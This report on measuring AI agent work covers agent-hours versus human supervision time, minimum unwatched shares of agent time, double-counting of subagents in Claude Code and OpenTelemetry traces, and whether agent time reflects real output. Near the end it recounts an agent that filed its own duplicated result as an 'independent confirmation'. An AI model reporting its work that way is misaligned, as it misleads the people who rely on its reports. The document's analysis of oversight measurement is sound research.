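Anthropic's best-known figure of this kind measures the share of work that Claude leads, not agent time. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the index weights tasks by the time a human would need for them. That share can't be converted into agent-hours, because one agent could do a week of human work in an afternoon, or fifty agents could spend all night on a task that a person would finish in a morning. Comparing OpenAI's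 5.7 with Anthropic's 26% therefore can't show which company's agents run for longer or with less supervision.

### The eight-hour workday

OpenAI calculated its ratio using a standard eight-hour workday and didn't measure how long researchers actually worked. If researchers worked ten hours a day, the same 24.8 agent-hours would come to about 2.5 agent-hours per hour of human work instead of 3.1.

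Even with that uncertainty, a sum of agent time can show that some work went unwatched, without any data on what people looked at. Suppose a person can follow only one agent at a time. In an eight-hour day, that person can watch at most eight agent-hours. If agents ran for 24.8 hours, at least 16.8 of them, or 68%, passed with nobody watching as the work happened. For any ratio $R$ above 1, the unwatched share is at least

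$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

At a ratio of 5.7, the minimum unwatched share of agent time is 82%. Before June, when the ratio was below 1, this argument could not have shown that any agent time went unwatched. Measures of single runs can't support such a conclusion because they don't count the other agents running at the same time.

Some of the unwatched time in the minimum may not have needed watching. Agents may have spent part of it waiting for a test or a computation, and for many tasks it is sensible for people to check the work after it is finished. If the 3.1 includes parent agents that were waiting for their subagents, even fewer hours needed watching.

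For most people, though, the real unwatched share is probably well above the minimum, because the calculation assumes that researchers watch agents all day, when they also go to meetings, read papers and plan experiments. Someone who spends two hours a day with agents and runs the average 24.8 agent-hours leaves at least 92% of that time unwatched. OpenAI's ratio would be 3.1 whether its researchers spent two or eight hours a day with their agents.

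## The view that the human's time is the thing to measure

Work is unsupervised when no human is directing or checking it. During an agent's three-hour run, someone might read every edit or nobody might be watching, so running time doesn't measure supervision. People who favour measuring the human's time therefore want to know how many minutes a human spent directing or checking the work.

They also argue that human attention is limited. A company can buy more agent time, but its staff can only work so many hours. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a software product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex, and single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. As Codex produced more code, the people who tested it became the bottleneck, and the team handed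 almost all review to other agents. Lopopolo calls human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource". This is one team's account of its own project, at the company that makes Codex, but it shows agent time growing well beyond what the people could follow.

If human attention is scarce, agent time matters only relative to it. In the example hour from the first section, the agents work for 170 minutes, not counting agent A's wait for its subagents. The user is at the desk for all 60 minutes, which gives 2.8 agent-minutes per minute of presence. But the user spends only 12 minutes instructing agents and reading their output, which gives 14.2 agent-minutes per minute of attention. The minimum unwatched share, calculated as in the previous section, is 65% if we count all the time at the desk as watched and 93% if we count only the 12 minutes of attention.

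OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays assumes eight hours per person, so it divides by the time people are at work. Dividing by the time they spend attending to agents requires a record of what they did during those hours.

### Seven people's transcripts

METR's *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), by Amy Deng, estimates the human's time from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff generated in January 2026. Deng wanted to see whether transcripts could be a cheaper way to estimate how much time AI saves, because experiments that make some people work without AI are becoming expensive.

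Deng measured human time by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person typed in several sessions during it. Someone who messaged three agents between 2:00 and 2:10 was therefore credited with ten minutes, not thirty, and nobody could accumulate more than 24 hours in a day.

The study averages concurrency only over the time when at least one session was active, so the average can't fall below one. Deng gives it both for top-level agents and for all agents including subagents.

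The time savings factor is a language model's estimate of the time an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, divided by the human time.

| Person | Average top-level agents | Average agents in total | Hours of use per active day | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 2.74 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 1.57 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 1.48 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
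| E | 1.19 | 1.29 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 1.38 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Allowing for variation from day to day, the savings ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times. Subagents added only 0.42 to A's average concurrency and at most 0.12 to anyone else's, so the parallel work in this group came mostly from people opening more threads.

Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open but averaged fewer than three active agents. This person switched often between projects and wrote detailed plans and checking instructions in advance, so agents could sometimes run for one to three hours or more. Person A also used a "Ralph Wiggum" loop, which gives an agent the same prompt file repeatedly until the job is done. Deng warns that such a loop can inflate concurrency because the agent may keep running without doing real work.

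People tended to save more time on days when they ran more agents at once. The pattern is weaker in the middle of the table, where F ran more agents at once than D or E but saved less time. A is also so far from everyone else that one person's habits may explain much of the pattern. Deng thinks that working in parallel may substantially increase the savings but says the data can't show that it does. The extra tasks that people take on in parallel may also be worth less.

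### Why time saved overstates the gain

The numerator of the time savings factor is an estimate. One model shortened each transcript, and another estimated how long an engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful parts of the work. Failed attempts and time spent setting up agents counted as zero. When Deng compared the second model's estimates with 34 human estimates, they were on average within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. Several staff members also estimated their own savings for a few days, and all of their estimates were lower than the study's figures for them.

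Deng treats the factor as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time in a sample of eight code changes. METR (2026) later put the general point as an inequality, in which "uplift" means the productivity gain from AI:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

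Old tasks are those a person would do on a typical day without AI, and new tasks are those the same person does once AI is available. Suppose someone spends an hour getting an agent to build a tool that would take ten hours by hand. The time saving is tenfold, but if that person would never have spent more than two hours on the tool, it is worth at most two hours of their work, so the gain in value is at most twofold.

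The hours spent without agents matter as well. In Deng's example, a researcher works four times as fast during four hours with Claude Code and then spends four hours in meetings. Over the whole day, the researcher is only 2.5 times as fast.

Epoch AI applied a similar judge to 7,524 code changes in OpenAI's public Codex repository, but it had no transcripts and so no record of human time, and could only compare the estimates with calendar days. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of the days on which someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026 contained work estimated to take an unaided engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI calls these estimates an upper bound on time saved and notes that METR's check of the judge doesn't apply to its own version. The figures also don't show whether a contributor spent two hours or fourteen on such a day.

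### Working on something else while an agent runs

METR (2026) found that people's own records of their time become unreliable when they run several agents. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 open-source developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The developers then reported how long each task took. Some who used agents found this hard because they often worked on an unrelated task while waiting for the agent to finish.

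Suppose an agent takes an hour on a task that needs ten minutes of the developer's time, and the developer spends the other fifty minutes on another task. Reporting the full hour makes AI look slow and counts those fifty minutes under both tasks. Ten minutes is the correct figure for human effort, but the developer can report it accurately only by tracking every switch between tasks. The developer can also spend the waiting time supervising other agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which tested an interface for running several coding agents, describes parallel coding as turning waiting time into active supervision.

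METR considers unreliable time records a smaller problem than selection. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for that reason. In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and 4% less for new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR calls these results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

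A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measures the human's time by design. It gave every participant a budget of eight active hours for the same task, which was to make a script that fine-tunes a model run faster, and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 active hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had only one task, participants' hours don't have to be divided between jobs. This speed-up compares only human hours, so it would be the same if the Fable 5 agents had run for twice as long.

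### Claude Code's active-time counter

Companies that use Claude Code can get a more direct measure from the software. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a counter of active time, in seconds, that excludes idle time. It separates time spent on keyboard interactions, labeled "user", from time spent running tools and generating the model's responses, labeled "cli".

An unofficial copy of the program's code, *source dump of claude code*, shows how such a counter can work, although the current version may differ. Each time the user types, the program checks how long ago the previous keyboard activity was and adds that gap to user time only if it is under five seconds. If someone types for thirty seconds, reads for four minutes and types again, the reading isn't counted, even though Anthropic lists reading responses among the activities that the counter tracks. The copied code also doesn't count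 typing while the agent in the same session is working.

Agent processing time is measured from when the first operation begins until no operation is running. Time when operations overlap in one process therefore counts only once. Three subagents that run at the same time for twenty minutes inside one process add twenty minutes, not sixty. Separate sessions appear to be timed separately, so three threads that each run for twenty minutes would add sixty minutes when a company sums them.

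By that logic, the example hour gives 130 minutes of processing, the same total as for the three threads under the rules of OpenAI's June study. The subagents add only the time that A spends waiting. A company couldn't separate the subagents' time afterwards, because the counter identifies the session but not whether a main agent or a subagent was active. Anthropic does attach that information to its counts of cost and tokens, the small units of text that models process.

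If the user in the example typed for four of the twelve minutes, the ratio of processing to typing would be 130 to 4, or about 32. A company could use this ratio to see whether a team's agents are doing more processing for each minute at the keyboard. But a rise wouldn't prove that people were supervising less. The ratio also rises when a test suite runs more slowly, or when a user spends an hour writing instructions in another program and pastes them in, which adds almost nothing to user time.

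Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, displays the split between human and Claude activity as a "productivity ratio" and tells customers that a higher Claude share means more output came directly from the agent. That is wrong if the split uses active time, because an agent that spends half an hour running a test that fails would increase its share without producing anything.

Anthropic also offers detailed traces, which record how long each tool call waited for the user's permission. A company could use these to subtract approval waits from agent time. A rule that counts every gap under 30 minutes can't do this. But the length of a wait doesn't show whether the user was studying the command or doing something else.

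### How long a gap counts as human time

In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the human share of session time depends heavily on how such gaps are counted. On SyFI, the project's public site, they label all the time between the previous event in a session and the user's next message "human thinking". By that definition, humans account for 91.6% of session time. The median gap is only 1.4 minutes, but one in a hundred lasts longer than 11 hours, so some of the time labelled as thinking must be sleep.

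When SyFI limits every gap to one hour, the human share drops to 64.3%. The average session contains about 37 minutes of agent work, counting both the model's writing and its tool calls, and 6.8 hours of human time without the limit or 1.1 hours with it. The ratio of human time to agent time is therefore about eleven to one without the limit and less than two to one with it. The one-hour limit is based on how long the model's servers keep a conversation ready for reuse, not on how long people think.

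This method also counts the same human minutes more than once when sessions run in parallel. In the example hour, agent C stops at 9:40 and agent B at 9:45. If the user sends each of them a new message at 10:00, the method counts 20 minutes of human thinking in C's session and 15 in B's, for a total of 35 minutes, although only 20 minutes passed. Deng's windows avoid this because each one counts once per person.

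### What typed messages miss

Typed messages are still a poor guide to attention. Suppose the only messages in the example hour are the three that start agents A, B and C, at 9:00, 9:05 and 9:10. They fall into two ten-minute windows, so Deng's method counts 20 minutes of human time, which gives 8.5 agent-minutes per human minute. The user actually gave the agents twelve minutes of attention. The method counts too much time for the messages and none for any reading after 9:20.

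A ten-minute window can greatly overstate the time spent on a short message. If person A's 11.3 hours a day are a sum of these windows, 68 one-minute messages could have produced that total. But an hour that an engineer spends reviewing code without typing is not counted.

The results for single sessions are even more sensitive. When person A typed in several sessions during one ten-minute window, Deng divided the ten minutes equally among them. In the most extreme case, A asked an agent to evaluate 23 software tools and sent only two messages. The judge estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes unaided, and the savings factor was 196, which implies that Deng counted about four minutes of human time for the session. If A had sent the same two messages while no other session needed attention, Deng would have counted at least ten minutes, and the factor would have been at most 79.

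When one agent starts another session, the log may record its instructions as a user's message, which adds human time where there was none. Deng checked 100 supposedly human messages from person A and found no obvious mistakes, so the true error rate is probably below about 3%, at least for that person in that month. Researchers would need to repeat the check wherever agents start more of the sessions.

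If an agent runs every night on a schedule and no one reads its output, there are no human minutes to divide by and the ratio is undefined. A company that averaged the ratio over its sessions would have to leave those runs out, although they are its least supervised work.

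## How to avoid counting a subagent's work twice

Totals of agent time, and ratios of agent time to human time, are accurate only if they count each agent's work once. This is harder when agents start other agents, because a typical log records a subagent's work both as one long tool call by the parent and as the subagent's own activity. Adding up the whole log therefore counts the same minutes or tokens more than once.

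### How activity logs nest

The most detailed logs of agent activity are traces, which record everything that software did in response to one request. A trace consists of spans, timed entries that can contain other spans.

In Claude Code, each user prompt opens a span that lasts for the whole turn. Every model request and tool call has its own span inside it, and a tool call's span contains two smaller ones, for the wait for permission and for the execution. As Anthropic describes, a subagent's model requests and tool calls go inside the span of the call that started it. In the example hour from the first section, agent A's trace would look roughly like this:

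```
A's turn                               9:00 to 10:00
├── A's model requests
├── A's 10 ordinary tool calls
├── call that starts subagent 1        9:20 to 9:40
│   └── its model requests and 30 tool calls
├── call that starts subagent 2        9:20 to 9:40
│   └── its model requests and 30 tool calls
└── call that starts subagent 3        9:20 to 9:40
    └── its model requests and 30 tool calls
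```

The subagents have no spans of their own here, so their work is recorded inside the spans of the calls that started them. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, instead has a span for each complete agent run, containing one span for each model request and one for each tool execution. The same work can therefore be nested inside more spans in one product than in another, and a script that adds up every span will give different totals.

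The example assumes that A waits for its subagents. When a subagent runs in the background, the length of the call that started it is a poor measure of how long the subagent worked. For those cases, Claude Code logs a separate event when a subagent finishes that records its run time and whether it ran in the background.

### Inclusive and exclusive time

Programmers dealt with the same problem long before AI agents when profiling, which measures where a program spends its time. Suppose a function runs for ten seconds and spends eight inside another function it calls. Its inclusive time, which includes the call, is ten seconds, and its exclusive time, which covers only its own work, is two. Adding both functions' exclusive times gives the correct ten seconds, while adding their inclusive times gives eighteen.

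Distributed tracing, which follows one request through several programs or servers, uses the same distinction. For a span $s$ that occupies the time interval $I_s$ and directly contains the spans $c$,

$$\text{inclusive}(s) = |I_s|, \qquad \text{exclusive}(s) = \Big|\, I_s \setminus \bigcup_c I_c \,\Big|$$

where the bars mean the length of time. The formula subtracts the time that the inner spans cover together, not the sum of their durations. This matters when subagents run in parallel. A's turn lasts 60 minutes, and each of the three starting calls lasts 20. Subtracting all three durations would leave A with no work of its own in the whole hour. The calls overlap completely, so they cover only 20 minutes, and A's own share is 40.

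To count agents, we need to apply the idea to whole agents instead of single spans. Taken literally, the formula would also subtract A's own model requests and ordinary tool calls, since they are spans inside the turn, and leave only the short gaps between them. An agent's exclusive time should include its own requests and ordinary tool calls and leave out only the time it spent waiting for other agents.

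When agents work in parallel, inclusive time can mean either elapsed time or total work. For A's turn, the elapsed time is 60 minutes and the total work is 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 agent-minutes. Token counts don't have this ambiguity, because two agents that each use 1,000 tokens use 2,000 in total whether or not they run at the same time.

### How counts go wrong

The most obvious mistake is to add the durations of parents and children. The agents in the example hour run for 190 minutes in total, including A's wait. Adding the three calls that start subagents raises the total to 250, because each call covers the same 20 minutes as the subagent inside it. Adding every span in a Claude Code trace would give an even higher total, since the turn's span contains the tool calls' spans, and each of those contains a span for the tool's execution.

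A count of actions can go wrong in a similar way, because some spans only wrap other spans. Vladimir's *When agent trace metrics lie* describes an agent that plans, searches and responds inside one outer span, so counting spans gives four steps instead of three. Vladimir suggests counting only the spans that contain no others. That works badly for Claude Code, where even a simple tool call contains separate spans for the permission wait and the execution, and so would count as two. It is safer to count tool-call spans by name and then decide how to treat those that only start another agent.

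Tokens are the hardest to check. Vladimir noticed the double counting while building a tool that compares agent traces, when the token counts came out at twice the true value. In the published example, an agent makes three model requests that use 700, 400 and 1,200 tokens, for a total of 2,300. If the span around the whole run also records that total, adding up all spans gives 4,600. The 400-token request happens inside a search tool's span, and if that span also recorded a subtotal, the sum would rise to 5,000.

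Double counting is often impossible to detect from the numbers alone. Suppose a parent span has a recorded cost of $0.05 and contains two spans that cost $0.02 and $0.03. The run cost $0.05 if the parent's figure is a subtotal, but $0.10 if that figure covers only the parent's own model request. This ambiguity is common with orchestrators, which do some reasoning themselves and delegate the rest.

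Vladimir adds up only the costs and tokens that a span reports, and treats a missing value as missing instead of zero. This gives the right total as long as the outer spans report nothing, but Vladimir acknowledges that it fails if they report subtotals.

Several products have had double-counting errors. According to Vladimir, Microsoft's Agent Framework put the model's name on the span for a whole agent run. Langfuse, a product for monitoring AI applications, treated any span with a model name as a model request and estimated its tokens, so it counted both the run and the requests inside it. Vladimir also reports that Braintrust, a similar product, fixed double counting between parent and child spans in one of its integrations. Chatwoot's *OpenTelemetry Instrumentation* supports the account of Langfuse, because Chatwoot puts the model's name only on the spans for model requests to keep Langfuse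 from counting costs twice.

Claude Code had a different fault with a similar effect. Anthropic states that before version 2.1.214, when a response's usage arrived in several parts, each extra part inflated the token and cost counters by roughly one full request. A response with usage in three parts would have been counted about three times. A company that compared its usage before and after the update could see a drop in the recorded figures even if its staff worked as before.

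### Two files for one subagent

Researchers who work from the files on a user's computer face a second kind of duplicate. Pearce shows in *Inside the subagent trace file* that Claude Code records a subagent's work in two files. The parent's file has a summary with the run's duration, tokens and number of tool calls, and a separate file has every step the subagent took.

In Pearce's made-up example, a subagent reads a task description and some files and posts two comments. The parent's summary lists 180,020 tokens and seven tool calls. The subagent's own file contains the same seven calls and the tokens for each model request. Adding the counts from both files would give about 360,000 tokens and fourteen calls.

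Pearce reads the summary's total as covering the whole run, which matches the example. Claude Code can also export usage data, called telemetry, to a company's own monitoring system. In that data, the event for a finished subagent has a field with almost the same name, but it covers only the last model request. Anthropic says it is "not a sum across the run". The last request in Pearce's example used 28,803 tokens, so treating that number as the total would miss 84% of the subagent's token use. The same event's count of tool calls does cover the whole run.

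Pearce checked these files in version 2.1.150 of Claude Code, when subagents couldn't start their own subagents. They now can, so a script written for that version may miss subagents started by other subagents.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions leave open

Most of these products use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define the fields that an agent's span should have. These conventions are in "Development", the earliest of the standard's stages.

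The spring 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's conventions recommends recording input and output tokens on the span for an agent run. The input figure should include cached tokens, which the provider has stored from earlier requests, but the conventions don't specify whether it should also include tokens from subagents' requests. A developer can therefore follow the conventions by recording either the agent's own use or a subtotal that includes its subagents. Vladimir argues that adding one sentence would settle the matter, by stating that a span's token and cost figures never include those of the spans below it.

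Under the conventions, an agent's span should also include the model's name whenever it is available. This field caused Langfuse to count twice, so a developer could trigger the error by following the standard.

OpenTelemetry's AI conventions have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release after version 1.37. OpenTelemetry says existing tools should not switch to a newer version by default, so two tools that follow the conventions may name and arrange their data differently. The conventions have since moved to a separate OpenTelemetry repository, which had no published releases as of June 2026.

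Agenta, a platform for building AI applications, avoids the ambiguity by storing both figures. Its "incremental" value is an exclusive count, covering one span alone, and its "cumulative" value is an inclusive count, covering the span and everything inside it. In Vladimir's example, the outer span would have an incremental value of zero and a cumulative value of 2,300. A user can get the total of 2,300 by adding the incremental values of all spans or by reading the cumulative value of the outermost one. Adding up the cumulative values would count the inner spans more than once.

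Honeycomb, another monitoring company, requires each span to be labeled with a conversation identifier, the agent's name and the type of operation. The operation types distinguish starting an agent from executing a tool and from sending a request to a model, so a user can leave out agent starts when counting actions. But a tool call that starts a subagent fits both of the first two types, so the labels are not always enough to separate them.

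### Fields that identify subagents in Claude Code

Claude Code's telemetry has enough information for a correct count, but no single field is sufficient.

| Field | Where it appears | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| `query_source` | token and cost counters | separating the main agent, subagents and auxiliary requests |
| `agent_id` and `parent_agent_id` | spans for model requests and tool calls | finding which agent did the work and which agent started it |
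| `workflow.run_id` | events and spans from a workflow's agents | collecting all the agents of one scripted workflow |
| `prompt.id` | events | connecting activity to a user's prompt |
| `tool_use_id` | tool-call spans and events | recognising two records of the same call |
| `blocked_on_user` | a span inside each tool call | finding how long the call waited for permission |

The main agent has no `agent_id`, and the subagents it starts directly have no `parent_agent_id`. A script that treats every agent without a `parent_agent_id` as a top-level agent would put A's three subagents in the same group as A, B and C. The script should identify top-level agents by their missing `agent_id` instead.

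Anthropic recommends measuring subagents' tokens and costs with the counters that have `query_source` set to "subagent". This category is slightly too broad because it also includes some automatic checks that users can set up to run at fixed points in a session. Those checks use an agent but don't produce a record of a finished subagent, so the counters won't always match the records of finished subagents.

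The prompt identifier is less reliable when subagents run in the background. Anthropic describes it in one place as linking all events from processing a single prompt, and in another as linking a prompt to all later events until the next prompt. These descriptions are equivalent if all work on the first prompt ends before the user sends a second. But if a subagent is still working on the first prompt when the user sends the second, its later events may carry the second prompt's identifier.

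The data a company exports also limits what it can reconstruct. Prompt and workflow identifiers appear only on events and spans, so a company that collects only the counters can tell how much its subagents cost but not which request led to the cost. Traces give the most detail, but they are still in beta and off by default.

### A procedure for counting

These steps work for any product that records which agent did what, though the names of the fields will differ.

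1. **Build the tree.** Assign each model request and tool call to exactly one agent, and attach each agent to the one that started it. Use identifiers where they exist, because nesting can mislead. In Chatwoot's traces, for example, an agent that takes over a conversation from another appears next to it, not inside it. Also look for missing spans. Anthropic warns that spans can disappear if Claude Code shuts down before it has sent them.

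2. **Remove duplicates.** Keep one record of each tool call and one token count for each model request. If a subagent's own records are available, leave out the parent's summary of them. Count distinct sessions instead of session starts, since Claude Code's session counter also goes up when a user resumes an old session or opens the screen that lists running agents.

3. **Mark the human inputs.** Don't rely on a "user" label. In Pearce's example, eight of the sixteen lines in the subagent's file have the type "user", and a human wrote none of them. One is the parent agent's instruction and the other seven are tool results. The field `isSidechain` marks every line in such a file as a subagent's. Permission records need similar care. In sessions that run without a person in the conversation, Claude Code can label an approval as the user's when it merely matches a rule that the user saved earlier.

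4. **Subtract waiting.** Take out the time an agent spent waiting for a human's permission and the time it spent waiting for another agent. The second kind is already in the total as the other agent's work. Waiting for a test suite is different, because no other agent's time covers it. It can stay in the total, preferably with a separate figure for how much of the total it makes up.

5. **Report the union, the sum and the peak.** The union is the elapsed time during which at least one agent was active. The sum is the total agent time $H$ from the earlier formula, and the peak is the highest concurrency. With $n(t)$ as in that formula,

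$$\text{union} = \big|\{t : n(t) \geq 1\}\big|, \qquad \text{peak} = \max_t n(t)$$

In the example hour, $n(t)$ rises from one to three as the user starts A, B and C. It rises to six at 9:20, when A starts its subagents, or to five if A isn't counted while it waits. It falls to two at 9:40 and to one at 9:45.

| Measure | Result | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time with any agent active | 60 minutes | 9:00 to 10:00 |
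| Time of top-level agents | 130 agent-minutes | 60 + 40 + 30 |
| Time of all agents | 190 agent-minutes | 130 + 3 × 20 |
| Time of all agents without A's wait | 170 agent-minutes | 190 − 20 |
| Time of all agents plus the starting calls (wrong) | 250 agent-minutes | 190 + 3 × 20 |
| Tool calls by top-level agents | 83 | 13 + 50 + 20 |
| Tool calls by all agents | 173 | 83 + 3 × 30 |
| Tool calls by all agents without the starting calls | 170 | 173 − 3 |
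| Peak of top-level agents | 3 | 9:10 to 9:40 |
| Peak of all agents | 6 | 9:20 to 9:40 |
| Peak of working agents | 5 | 9:20 to 9:40, without A |

The unwatched share of the work depends on which total we use. We said earlier that this share is at least 65% if the user watches for the full hour, but that figure leaves out A's wait. Including the wait raises the minimum to 68%, while counting only top-level agents lowers it to 54%. The mistaken total of 250 would raise it to 76%, so double counting makes the work look less supervised than it was.

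The union is the same with or without A's wait, because other agents were working throughout it. The union is also the only one of the three times that cannot exceed 24 hours for one day, so if it comes to 26 hours, the calculation has counted something twice.

### Whether a subagent's work is a new run

Even with a perfect log, people can still disagree about, for example, whether an orchestrator's instruction to a subagent starts a new run or continues the run that the human started.

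If subagents continue the human's run, the example hour has three runs, of 60, 40 and 30 minutes, and the median is 40 minutes. If each subagent starts a new run, the same work counts as six runs, and the median falls to 25 minutes.

Claude Code's own records can support counting a subagent's work either as part of the session that started it or as a separate session. Its traces group everything that follows from a prompt under that prompt. But Pearce found that each subagent has its own file and session identifier on disk, so a researcher who counted identifiers in those files would find six sessions where the user had opened three threads.

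When measuring how long agents work without human direction, it makes more sense to count a subagent's work as part of the run the human started. No person gives a new instruction when an agent delegates, so delegation shouldn't start a new run. Otherwise, a scripted workflow could use 24 agents in a row for 20 minutes each and work unattended for eight hours, but its longest recorded run would be 20 minutes.

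Treating each subagent as a new run is better for studying reliability. The orchestrator writes a new instruction, and the subagent can misunderstand it even if the orchestrator understood the human. Suppose one of A's subagents misreads its instruction and everything else goes well. Counting subagents separately gives one failure in six runs and shows which instruction the subagent misread. Counting only the runs the human started gives at most one failure in three, and none if A repairs the mistake.

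A log could support both counts if it recorded what started each agent. *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans* (Krishnachaitanyakc, April 2026) proposes that OpenTelemetry label each start of an agent as "direct" or "agent". It argues that nesting can't replace this label, because nesting shows only that one agent ran during another's work, not that the other deliberately delegated to it.

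The label would make it easy to separate delegated work, but it wouldn't identify human inputs. "Direct" would also cover scheduled jobs and starts by ordinary software, so an agent that runs every night would have the same label as one that a person had just instructed. The proposal uses "direct" instead of "user" to avoid implying that a human started the agent.

### Whether a waiting orchestrator is active

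The other disagreement is over whether agent A counts as active between 9:20 and 9:40. One reason to count it is that its turn is still open. A keeps its instructions and permissions, and it will act on the subagents' results without asking anyone. Someone who wants to know how many agents could act without further human input, or how many a system must keep open at once, should count six.

But during those twenty minutes, A's subagents do all of its work. Five working agents and 170 agent-minutes are the better figures for measuring activity or for estimating how often something goes wrong per hour of work.

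The difference grows with each layer of delegation. Suppose a main agent starts a subagent, which starts a second, which starts a third, and each waits for the one it started. If the last agent works for 20 minutes, a count that includes waiting adds 80 agent-minutes. Claude Code allows this many layers by default, so agent time could rise fourfold just because the agents organised the same job differently.

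Subtracting the whole period removes real work if the parent keeps working while its subagents run. If A had spent five of the twenty minutes reading early results, its own time would be 45 minutes and the total for all agents would be 175. The person counting would have to find those five minutes in A's own model requests and tool calls, because the calls that started the subagents would still run from 9:20 to 9:40.

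## Whether more agent-hours mean more work done

Even a total that counts every agent exactly once measures only how long agents ran. Some people who add up agent time treat it as labor, counting ten agent-hours as roughly ten hours of work. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that its staff were deploying "an exponentially growing amount of agentic labor".

Critics reply that running time measures activity rather than work done. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) makes this argument about tokens, commits and lines of code, which are easy to collect but don't correspond to effort. A mechanical cleanup can change thousands of lines in an afternoon, while a two-line fix can take hours of investigation. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and wants a measure that customers can convert into money, but its argument applies equally well to agent-hours.

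### Runtime, human-equivalent time and accepted output

Runtime is how long agents were active. Human-equivalent time is how long a person would have needed for the same task without AI. Accepted output is the part of the result that someone kept, such as a fix that an engineer merged into the program.

Suppose a user gives four agents the same bug at once, and an engineer would have needed an hour and a half to fix it. Each agent works for 30 minutes and proposes a fix. The user merges one and closes the other three.

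| | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Runtime | 0.5 agent-hours | 2 agent-hours |
| Human-equivalent time of the merged fix | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Accepted output | one fix | one fix |

Treating runtime as labor would credit the four agents with four times as much work. Adding up the estimated human-equivalent time of each attempt would be even worse, since it would give six hours for a bug that would take a person 90 minutes to fix.

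The extra attempts may still be worth running. If each has a 40% chance of producing a good fix and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Using four times the agent-hours therefore slightly more than doubles the chance of getting a good fix.

In practice, agents that run the same model tend to try the same things. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) compared twenty independent runs on research questions and found that any two of them shared about 18% of the documents they retrieved. After adjusting for this overlap, the twenty runs counted as only about 4.6. That agrees with the usual formula for the effective size of a correlated sample, where $N$ is the number of runs and $\rho$ is the average overlap:

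$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho} = \frac{20}{1 + 19 \times 0.178} \approx 4.6$$

With the same overlap, four runs would count as about 2.6. The calculation covers what the agents looked up, not whether their answers were right, so it's only a rough guide to how much each extra attempt adds.

Cognition tries to count only accepted work when it estimates human-equivalent time. An agent reviews each finished Devin session. A session that proposed code changes counts only if someone merged at least one of them. The reviewing agent then estimates how long a human would have taken to produce the same output, leaving out Devin's retries and the time it spent setting up the software.

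Across 233 sessions, the estimates correlated at 0.74 with users' own on a logarithmic scale, and about half were within a factor of two of them. The users were Cognition's customers, and some gave their estimates in interviews with the company, which may have biased their answers. Acceptance is also an imperfect test of value because, as Cognition notes, an engineer can merge a change with a subtle bug that later takes up more time than the agent saved.

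### Where the extra agent time goes

Agents can duplicate work even when nobody asks for several attempts. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes and a log of attempts while working on libexpat, a software library. Two of them independently chose the same next change, submitted it two minutes apart, and got identical scores. The second agent had read the shared log only at the start of its session. When it noticed the duplication, it filed its own result as an independent confirmation.

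Removing duplicates afterwards doesn't recover the lost time. In *TIDE* (2026), parallel agents that shared no information searched the same material for problems and converged on only a couple of distinct ones. Merging their overlapping reports did not help, because no agent had found the remaining problems.

Agents also repeat each other's reading. In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with systems in which an orchestrator calls specialised subagents to fix bugs. With one model, one of these systems, HyperAgent, wrote an average of 48,500 tokens per bug, against 16,800 for the single agent, and used about two and a half times as much energy. Part of the excess came from subagents that started without memory of earlier searches, reopened the same files and copied out the same passages. When Cho and colleagues added a search agent that remembered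 earlier lookups, energy use fell by 11% to 30% and the systems fixed at least as many bugs. The subagents in this study took turns, and subagents that run at the same time have even less chance to reuse each other's reading.

Coordination takes time too. In *SwarmBench*, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running, but it saved no more time through parallel work than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of subagents.

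Some agents finish their own tasks but produce results that don't work together. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of requests for changes to the same program. In some pairs, the two requests required changes to the same code that clashed unless they were designed together. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that received both requests satisfied them 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, satisfied both 16% of the time. For pairs that only had to agree on a shared interface, the success rate fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two.

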